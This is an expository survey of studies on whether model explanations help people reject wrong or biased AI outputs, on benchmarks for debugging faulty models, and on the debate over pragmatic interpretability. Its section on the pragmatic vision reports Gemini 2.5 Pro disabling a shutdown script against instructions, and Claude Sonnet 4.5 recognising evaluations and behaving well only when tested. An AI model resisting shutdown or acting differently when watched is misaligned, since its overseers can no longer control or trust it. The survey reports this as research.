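*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. To measure them, researchers often have people answer a question alone, then show them the model's answer and let them change their own. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree at first about 100 X-rays, each of which shows either a fracture or no fracture:

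| | Doctor switches to the model's answer | Doctor keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor wrong at first (70 X-rays) | 28 | 42 (under-reliance) |
| Model wrong, doctor right at first (30 X-rays) | 12 (over-reliance) | 18 |

The doctor ends up right about 46 of the 100. She switches 40% of the time in both rows, so she can't tell good advice from bad.

Suppose an explanation makes her more willing to switch to the model's answer, and she now does so 60% of the time whether the model is right or wrong. She is then right about 42 + 12 = 54 X-rays, a rise of 8 points, though she is no better at telling when the model is wrong. If the model had been right about only 30 of the disputed X-rays, the same explanation would have lowered her score from 54 to 46. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation helps people reject errors. To do that, the explanation has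 to make them switch more often when the model is right, less often when it is wrong, or both.

The table also leaves out every X-ray on which the doctor and the model make the same mistake. This omission matters for bias because a recruiter who has the same bias as the model will see no reason to overrule it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies found gains from explanations only when the model alone did better than both the person and the best human-model team. In that case, anything that makes people accept more advice will tend to raise their accuracy. The researchers therefore used a model about as accurate as the people it advised, on three datasets. People and model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether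 it was right or wrong.

Some medical studies have the same weakness as the earlier work. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the study could not detect over-reliance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, though the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

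In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, with and without image explanations. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

### Practice at finding a model's mistakes

Perhaps people accept bad advice because they have never seen the model fail. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested whether practice at debugging a model would teach people when to trust it. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from BERT and highlights from LIME. Nobody told them how accurate the model was. The experiment had three stages:

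1. Participants judged ten reviews, first alone and then with the model's advice, which was right about eight of them.
2. They worked through eight more reviews. Three groups marked whether the advice was right, corrected the highlights, and received feedback. A control group of 57 people judged the same eight reviews without feedback.
3. Everyone judged another ten reviews, and the advice was again right about eight.

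These are the average results for the three groups that practised debugging:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was wrong | 36% | 39% |

Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad before they practised, and practice did not help. The last row is less certain than the others because each person received only two wrong pieces of advice per round. Accuracy fell significantly after the practice, but the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, one of which was a control, so the practice may not have caused the fall.

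He and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early made people underrate it. On average, participants thought it was right about six reviews in ten, when the true figure was eight. The exercise may have reinforced this, because the model was wrong about half the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. The group that saw the worst advice first had the largest fall in how often it switched to correct advice, from 43% to 29%. But the order of the practice reviews made no statistically significant difference, so this larger fall is only weak evidence for their suggestion.

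The feedback also taught people little about BERT. For example, they might be told that the highlight on "hotel" should have been neutral instead of a sign of a fake review. The researchers based the right highlights on guidelines for spotting fake reviews, which describe how a careful reader should judge a word, not how BERT uses it. People may therefore have learned to correct LIME highlights that accurately showed how BERT used a word. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, by contrast, people who had learned which words influenced BERT in general became much better at changing its answers.

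### Judging whether a prediction is fair

Even when people can't tell whether a prediction is accurate, they may be able to see that it is unfair. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of predictions about which defendants would reoffend, from 1 to 7. The predictions came from a simple model trained on the COMPAS data. Half the participants saw a model trained on the original data, and half saw one trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

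- *Influence*: plus and minus signs showing how much each feature counts in the model.
- *Demographic*: for each feature, the share of similar people in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- *Sensitivity*: the changes to this defendant that would reverse the prediction, such as a different race.
- *Case-based*: the share of defendants with identical records who had the predicted outcome, or the most similar defendant if there were none.

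The first two explanations describe the whole model or its data, while the others concern one defendant. In some cases, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the rest, and the difference in ratings was generally larger when the explanation concerned one defendant. They also rated the model trained on the altered data as fairer.

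The sensitivity style, which puts a counterfactual test into words, exposed unfairness most clearly, but only to people who objected to the use of race. About a third of the participants considered using race fair or had no opinion, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one.

In ordinary use, people would also have fewer chances to notice when race decided a prediction. This happened for only 23 of roughly 1,000 defendants, all of them close to the model's dividing line, but Dodge and colleagues made such cases a third of what each participant saw. A judge who read the explanations for ten defendants chosen at random would have about a 20% chance of seeing at least one such case.

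Schoeffer and colleagues found in 2022 that people who thought a model was unfair overruled it more often, including when this made the outcomes less fair. Seeing a model as unfair therefore doesn't always lead people to better decisions.

### Bias that depends on gender or on a college

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measured both what people thought of a biased model and what they decided. The 350 participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The model predicted that 60% of the men would, but only 40% of the women. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly, while others saw one that used the applicant's college and counted a women's college against the applicant, much as a career gap counted against applicants in the invented hiring example.

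Some participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and others saw only the prediction. After ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that US guidelines require at least 80%. Some participants in the college version also saw a chart of which colleges had mostly women students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

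The table shows the average change in fairness rating and parity. The fairness rating runs from 1 to 5, and a lower rating means people recognised the model as less fair. Parity is the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, and it was about 0.67 for the model alone. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The college columns cover people who received both disclosures.

| | Gender: fairness rating | Gender: parity | College: fairness rating | College: parity |
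|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosure, for people without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosure, for people with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Both, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

When the model used gender, explanations helped people see that it was unfair, but they did not help when it used college. In both cases, explanations made people's decisions less fair. People who saw explanations accepted 13 percentage points fewer women when the model used gender and 7 points fewer when it used college, while the change for men was not significant.

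The participants' written comments suggest that this happened because the bar chart gave some of them a reason to agree with the model. Without explanations, people judged colleges by their own ideas of quality. When shown explanations, some adopted the model's view and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good one. Wang, Liang and Yin reported a similar effect in 2023. In their experiment on rental housing, explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the researchers had removed the model's advice.

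Disclosure undid this harm in the college version, where people often didn't already know what was disclosed. But people given both explanations and disclosure made decisions only about as fair as those given neither. Disclosure without explanations did not significantly improve parity, but those groups were smaller, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

Explanations appeared to raise accuracy by 4 points in the gender version and 2 points in the college version. However, the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid less often, which meant that someone who followed the model's bias was more likely to be scored as accurate.

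Parity doesn't show whether people overruled the right predictions, either. Someone who has just read about the 80% guideline can meet it by accepting a few more women at random. In the college version, accuracy fell by about 2 points after the disclosure, and people accepted more applicants who would not repay. The disclosure didn't sway some participants, one of whom wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

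### Showing people the bias itself

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of explanation, a chart of the model's overall bias. A red line showed how large the bias was and which racial group it favoured, and bars showed how much each feature contributed. The participants were 48 people born and living in the United States, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. None were experts in parole.

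Each participant decided whether to grant parole to a series of offenders, based on a photograph, personal details and a criminal record. The records came from the COMPAS data, but the researchers had removed the link between criminal history and race or sex. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a bias chart. The order of these conditions varied.

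The researchers did not use a real model. They assigned the recommendations so that half were right, and used random numbers to draw the charts, half showing high bias and half showing low bias. This let them control what people saw, but it also meant that neither the recommendation nor the chart contained any information about whether an offender would commit another crime.

To measure fairness, Daish and colleagues calculated how differently each participant treated men and women, or Black and White offenders, and ignored the direction of the difference. These are the average gaps in percentage points, with a last row added to show what luck alone would produce:

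| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendations (16) | With recommendations and bias charts (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in parole denied, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Gap in parole denied, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in accuracy expected from luck | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The gaps shrank on every measure, and the change was statistically significant on seven of the ten tested. The claim in the paper's title is based on these results. But the number of decisions also doubled from one condition to the next, which alone would make the gaps smaller.

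With eight decisions, a participant judges four men and four women. If she has no bias but happens to be right about three of the men and two of the women, her gap is 25 points. With 32 decisions she judges 16 of each, and the gap due to chance tends to be smaller. The last row of the table gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about as accurate as the participants were. This gap falls as fast as the participants' gaps did, so the results would look much the same if the charts had no effect.

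Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but they give no figures from it. They could check by recalculating the gaps from eight randomly chosen decisions in each condition. Recording which group each gap favours would also help, because chance gaps are equally likely to favour either group and would tend to cancel out, though real biases in opposite directions would cancel out too.

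Their other main result has a similar weakness. Overall accuracy did not change (60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8%), but the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% to 53.5% and then 62.8%. The 45.3% is strange because half the offenders in each condition had reoffended, so if people were right 60% of the time, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The average could be this low if the calculation gave a score of zero to people who denied nobody parole, or nobody in one group. Such scores would be more common with 8 decisions than with 32, so the average would rise even if nobody made better decisions.

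The bias charts did not make people significantly more likely to reject recommendations. Participants agreed with 58.9% of them without the charts and 56.6% with them. When asked about the charts, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system's usability 65 out of 100 with the charts and 73 without. The study therefore leaves open whether bias charts make decisions fairer. A better test would use a real biased model and the same number of decisions in each condition.

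### Which outputs to reject

None of these experiments clearly shows that an explanation helped people reject wrong outputs while still accepting right ones. The most useful information was the disclosure that mostly women attended certain colleges, because it told people about a fault in the model that they could look for in a new application. The charts of individual predictions gave people reasons to accept the output, and the debugging exercise taught them that the model could be wrong but not when it was wrong.

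People who know about a bias still have to work out which predictions it changed. In the loan experiment, they could do this from the bar chart by ignoring the bar for gender or college and checking whether the remaining bars still pointed to late repayment. Some participants did this, including one who agreed that a woman would repay late because her application had many other weaknesses. Others counted the biased bar among an applicant's weaknesses even after being told about the bias, and so accepted rejections that the other bars did not support.

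A program could leave out the biased bar and show people the corrected prediction, but a lender that can do this can usually correct the model too. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that fixing a known bias in the model would be better than relying on people to overrule it. Disclosure makes more sense for an organisation that rents its model and can measure the bias but can't change the model.

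## Testing whether the explanation caused the improvement

To judge how much an explanation contributed to a repair, researchers need a baseline from similar engineers who attempted the same repair without it.

### A fair comparison

1. Plant a fault in a model, or choose one whose cause is already known, and confirm that the model has it.
2. Fix the budget and the access. Everyone gets the same time, computing power, data and tools, and the same permission to look inside the model.
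3. Divide the repairers at random into three groups. One gets no explanation, one gets the explanation, and one gets a plain description of the fault.
4. Score each repaired model on data that nobody used for the repair, including cases in which the fault matters.
5. Check whether the repair damaged anything else the model does.
6. Repeat with more repairers and other faults.

Suppose a broken model scores 50 out of 100, and the three groups get these average results:

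| | Score after repair | Gain over the broken model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 |
| Explanation | 68 | 18 |
| Told the fault | 90 | 40 |

Repairers gained 18 points with the explanation and 10 without it, so the explanation added 8 points. A team that compared the model only before and after the repair would credit the explanation with all 18. Knowing the fault added 30 points (90 − 60), so the explanation provided 27% of the benefit of knowing the fault.

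The average score of the group that knew the fault shows how much there was to gain from finding it. If that group had averaged only 62, even a perfect diagnosis would have added little, because the difficulty would have been in fixing the fault. Its actual average of 90 is not a strict upper limit, because a good explanation could suggest a fix that a plain description of the fault leaves out.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. The people who used EluciDebug to sort hockey and baseball messages had both explanations and a richer way to give feedback, so nobody can tell which of the two helped. A stricter comparison would add a fourth group that gets meaningless explanations in the same format, such as saliency maps from a network with scrambled weights. If this group also reached 68, the benefit must have come from something other than the content of the explanation, perhaps looking at the examples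 more carefully.

Repetition matters because repairs vary a great deal in how well they score. Suppose six repairs without the explanation scored 52, 55, 58, 60, 64 and 71, and six with it scored 57, 61, 66, 70, 74 and 80. The averages are 60 and 68, but the 95% confidence interval for the explanation's benefit runs from about −2 to 18 points. With 24 repairs in each group and the same averages and spread of scores, it would run from about 3.5 to 12.5.

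Checking whether a change damaged the model can also alter the conclusion. Orgad and colleagues recommend running standard tests of a model's general abilities after any change to its internals. For example, editing a neuron that is supposed to control the tone of a review should not change the facts in the review.

### Four earlier setups

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, sorted earlier experiments into four setups:

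| Setup | What people do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | Study a faulty model's answers, with or without explanations | They identify the fault and judge correctly whether to trust the model |
| Model comparison | Choose between two models with similar test scores, one of which has a fault | They choose the sound one |
| Identify and improve | Name features to remove, or correct the explanations, before a program changes the model | The model's test score rises |
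| Data contamination | Look for training examples that researchers have altered | They find the altered examples, and correcting them raises the score |

The experiment with wolves in snow uses the first setup, and Koh and Liang's search for flipped spam labels uses the last. In the first two setups nobody repairs anything, so success shows at most that people noticed a fault. "Identify and improve" does measure a repair, but it uses the whole change in test score. In the invented case above, that change is 18 points, more than twice what the explanation contributed. None of the four setups includes a group that knows the fault.

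Idahl and colleagues were mainly concerned with the faults themselves. They wanted models that give right answers for the wrong reasons, because the error rate alone exposes a model with damaged weights. They therefore recommend planting a *decoy*, a spurious signal added to the training data, and they describe its strength with two measures:

productivity = examples with the decoy that have its most common label / all examples with the decoy

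coverage = examples with the decoy / all examples

The hospital tag on the invented knee X-rays has a productivity of 90% (450/500) and a coverage of 50% (500/1,000). If either number is too low, the model may not learn the decoy.

A decoy should also look natural. An earlier dataset of film reviews had the word "text" inserted at random places in positive sentences and "video" in negative ones. This made the sentences ungrammatical, so a person who read a few of them could notice the decoy without an explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative example that contained the word "movie". The remaining sentences were ordinary English, but every one that contained "movie" was labelled positive. To check that BERT had learned this pattern, they tested it on sentences containing the word. It was right 47.5% of the time, no better than chance.

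Fewer than 3.3% of the examples contained "movie", so someone who read explanations for 20 random sentences would have at most a 49% chance of seeing the decoy. Many experiments avoid this problem by showing people only examples that contain the fault. Idahl and colleagues want researchers to measure how quickly people find a fault as well as whether they find it. They proposed a shared collection of faulty models for this purpose but did not build one.

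### EvalXRL

EvalXRL, the benchmark of deliberately broken agents that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, comes much closer to the full comparison, but it has no results. It tests explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, which are software agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.

A language model working as a programmer, which they call the coder, does the repairs. Each one would go as follows:

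1. The researchers plant a fault in the code that trains a game-playing or machine-controlling agent, or in the agent's environment.
2. The coder, for instance Claude Opus 4.8, gets the source code, the faulty agent and a folder with the software and instructions for one explanation method.
3. It runs experiments, uses the method as often as its budget allows, and changes or retrains the agent. It has no internet access, so it can't look up a solution.
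4. A separate program, which the coder can't alter, scores the repaired agent.

The researchers would repeat this at least six times for each combination of fault and method. They would also run the coder without any method, and with a description of the fault.

One of the planned faults is in a game on a grid of 36 squares, where large treasures are worth 10 points and small ones 1. The agent discounts rewards that are further away, valuing a reward that is k steps away at γᵏ times its size. The number γ should be 0.99, but the researchers set it to 0.3:

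| | Small treasure, 1 step away | Large treasure, 5 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.51 |
| γ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The faulty agent goes for the small treasure. One explanation method splits the agent's expected reward into its sources, and it might show that the agent expects almost nothing from large treasures. But the coder can also read the source code, where a γ of 0.3 would look odd to any experienced programmer. If the coder finds the fault that way, the explanation method adds little.

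Rachum and colleagues say that finding the planned faults requires reasoning about the agent's behaviour, not just reading code. This claim is more convincing for another of their faults, in which a controller that learned to cool a data centre in summer now has to do it in winter, because the controller's code contains no mistake.

They would calculate the score like this:

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

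Here "healthy" means the performance of an agent without the fault. If the healthy model in the invented case scores 100, the three groups get 0.20, 0.36 and 0.80, and the explanation adds 0.16. The main score can't go below zero, so a useless repair and a harmful one would both score zero. Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to report a second version without that limit, in which a repair that lowered the model from 50 to 40 would score −0.2.

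They expect repairs to be worse with at least one method than with none. This could happen if the method reports a true symptom unrelated to the cause and the coder spends its time on that symptom. Noisy tools distracted the agent in AuditBench in a similar way. They also expect different methods to suit different faults, in which case a single ranking of methods would mislead engineers.

### Can a coding agent stand in for an engineer?

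A coding agent is much cheaper than a human engineer, so it is practical to repeat each repair many times. Rachum and colleagues also point out that agents now do some of the debugging that engineers used to do, so knowing which explanations help an agent is useful.

We would learn less about people from the results. Rachum and colleagues admit that a method could help the coder and not a person, but they think a method that fails with the coder is unlikely to help a person either. The second claim seems doubtful for methods designed for people to look at. One candidate method picks out short video clips of an agent's most important moments. A person might see at once that a simulated car keeps drifting out of its lane, while a language model might get little from the same clip. Rachum and colleagues suggest having about 12 people with software experience judge the same explanations as the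 coder, as a check. Until someone does this, they regard EvalXRL as a filter to use before studies with people, not a replacement for them.

A language model used as the coder might also recognise a standard bug without help, because its training data described it. Rachum and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite from memory which parts of a small language model complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The group without an explanation method partly controls for this, because its score would rise too, but a high score in that group leaves less room for any method to show a benefit. The researchers plan to include new combinations of faults that the coder's training data can't have described.

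Two details of the design could also decide which method wins. One is the folder the coder receives, because two folders for the same method could get different scores if one has better examples. The other is how many times the coder may use the method. In a study of the search tool ASQ-IT, participants who instead watched a fixed selection of clips made more correct first guesses. ASQ-IT's advantage appeared only after people had gone back to check their ideas.

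Even a perfect coder would be working on faults that researchers invented. Real systems also fail because of corrupted data or mismatched software versions, which the planned set of faults doesn't cover.

### Truth and usefulness as standards

The comparison tests whether an explanation is useful for repair. Researchers disagree about whether they should judge explanations that way at all.

Orgad and colleagues think usefulness should be a main criterion, though they include uses other than repair. They rate research on *concreteness*, which is how precisely it specifies what someone should do, and *validation*, which is how well experiments support doing it. For the invented hospital, "saliency maps could make diagnosis safer" is neither concrete nor validated. "Mask the corner of all 1,000 training images and retrain" is concrete, and it becomes validated when the retrained model does better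 at the second hospital. By these measures, EvalXRL is currently concrete but not validated.

They argue that researchers have too little reason to do the validation, because a new method alone is enough to get a paper published. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough. They call it "grading on a curve" when researchers compare explanation methods only with each other and not with the ordinary alternatives.

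Lee and colleagues set standards for claims about how a model works. A claim should be *falsifiable*, so that some test could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, so that the method finds the same mechanism on another run or on somewhat different data. It should also be *predictive*, so that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in untried conditions. "The model reads the tag" can meet all three standards. Pasting a tag onto a healthy knee could disprove it, a second analysis should find the tag again, and the claim implies that accuracy will fall to 50% at a hospital without tags.

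Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention (which words a model weighs most) | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a particular claim made with one of these methods could deserve a higher or lower rating than the one in its row.

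A claim can meet these standards without being useful. Engineers might establish exactly which unit responds to closing brackets and have no reason to change it. A model can also improve without anyone having to understand it, as the book-pulling robot did. So a team that says an explanation improved its model needs evidence that the explanation was true and that people who had it did better than people who didn't.

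### The case for pragmatic research

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how one research team came to judge its work by usefulness. The team had hoped to fully explain how neural networks compute their answers. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reproduced a model's activations. Looking back, the researchers could not say how useful a smaller reconstruction error was. They learned far more from tasks whose results they could check, such as the comparison between SAE features and linear probes.

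The team now starts with a distant goal, which in its case is the safety of future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It then chooses a *proxy task*, something it can measure on today's models that would show progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a statement that shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

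The Google DeepMind team's main example involves a model's internals. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then identified a direction in the model's activations linked with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did no better. The edit might have caused some of the bad behaviour, though the Google DeepMind team doubts it. If the team is right, a partial understanding of the model was enough to correct a misleading test result, although it did not make the model behave better.

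### The case for curiosity

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied to the team's post with a story about Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. A commenter on the post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how people would use their theories.

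Orgad and colleagues say the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of model. That discovery would have scored nothing on a benchmark of repairs. Even the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Google DeepMind reports that the group behind that work finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a final result but not for reaching it.

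The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues don't want every project to be useful immediately. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should explore freely, and concedes that exploration may produce the biggest breakthroughs. It recommends limiting this exploration, often to two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the finding. Two weeks seems short for developing a new theory, but the team accepts longer periods for some kinds of research.

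Uncertainty about which research will be useful is a good reason to fund some research that has no planned use. But it does not support a claim that an explanation has already improved a model, because researchers can measure whether it did.

### Explanations owed to the people affected

An explanation can also be useful to someone who isn't trying to improve the model. Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application because the lender's records show two late payments that belong to another customer. If the lender tells the applicant that late payments were the reason, she can point out the mistake and get a new decision. The model would still make as many errors on test data as before, so this explanation would score zero in an experiment that measured only repairs to the model.

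Davis and colleagues deny that explanations have value in themselves, but they think it is worth measuring whether explanations help people challenge a decision. They suggest giving people a model's decision, with or without an explanation, and asking what would have to change for a better outcome. In another version, people work out whether a wrong decision came from incorrect data, biased data or a bad inference. Both experiments would measure the person's performance rather than the model's.

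One can also argue that the applicant is owed a reason even if she can do nothing with it, because a lender should have to account for how it uses its power over her. European law partly reflects this idea. Orgad and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions, and that EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and gives people a right to human intervention.

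On this view, the lender would still have a duty to explain even if an experiment found no practical benefit. But the reason it gives would have to be true, which the lender can check by removing the late payments from her record and rerunning the model.
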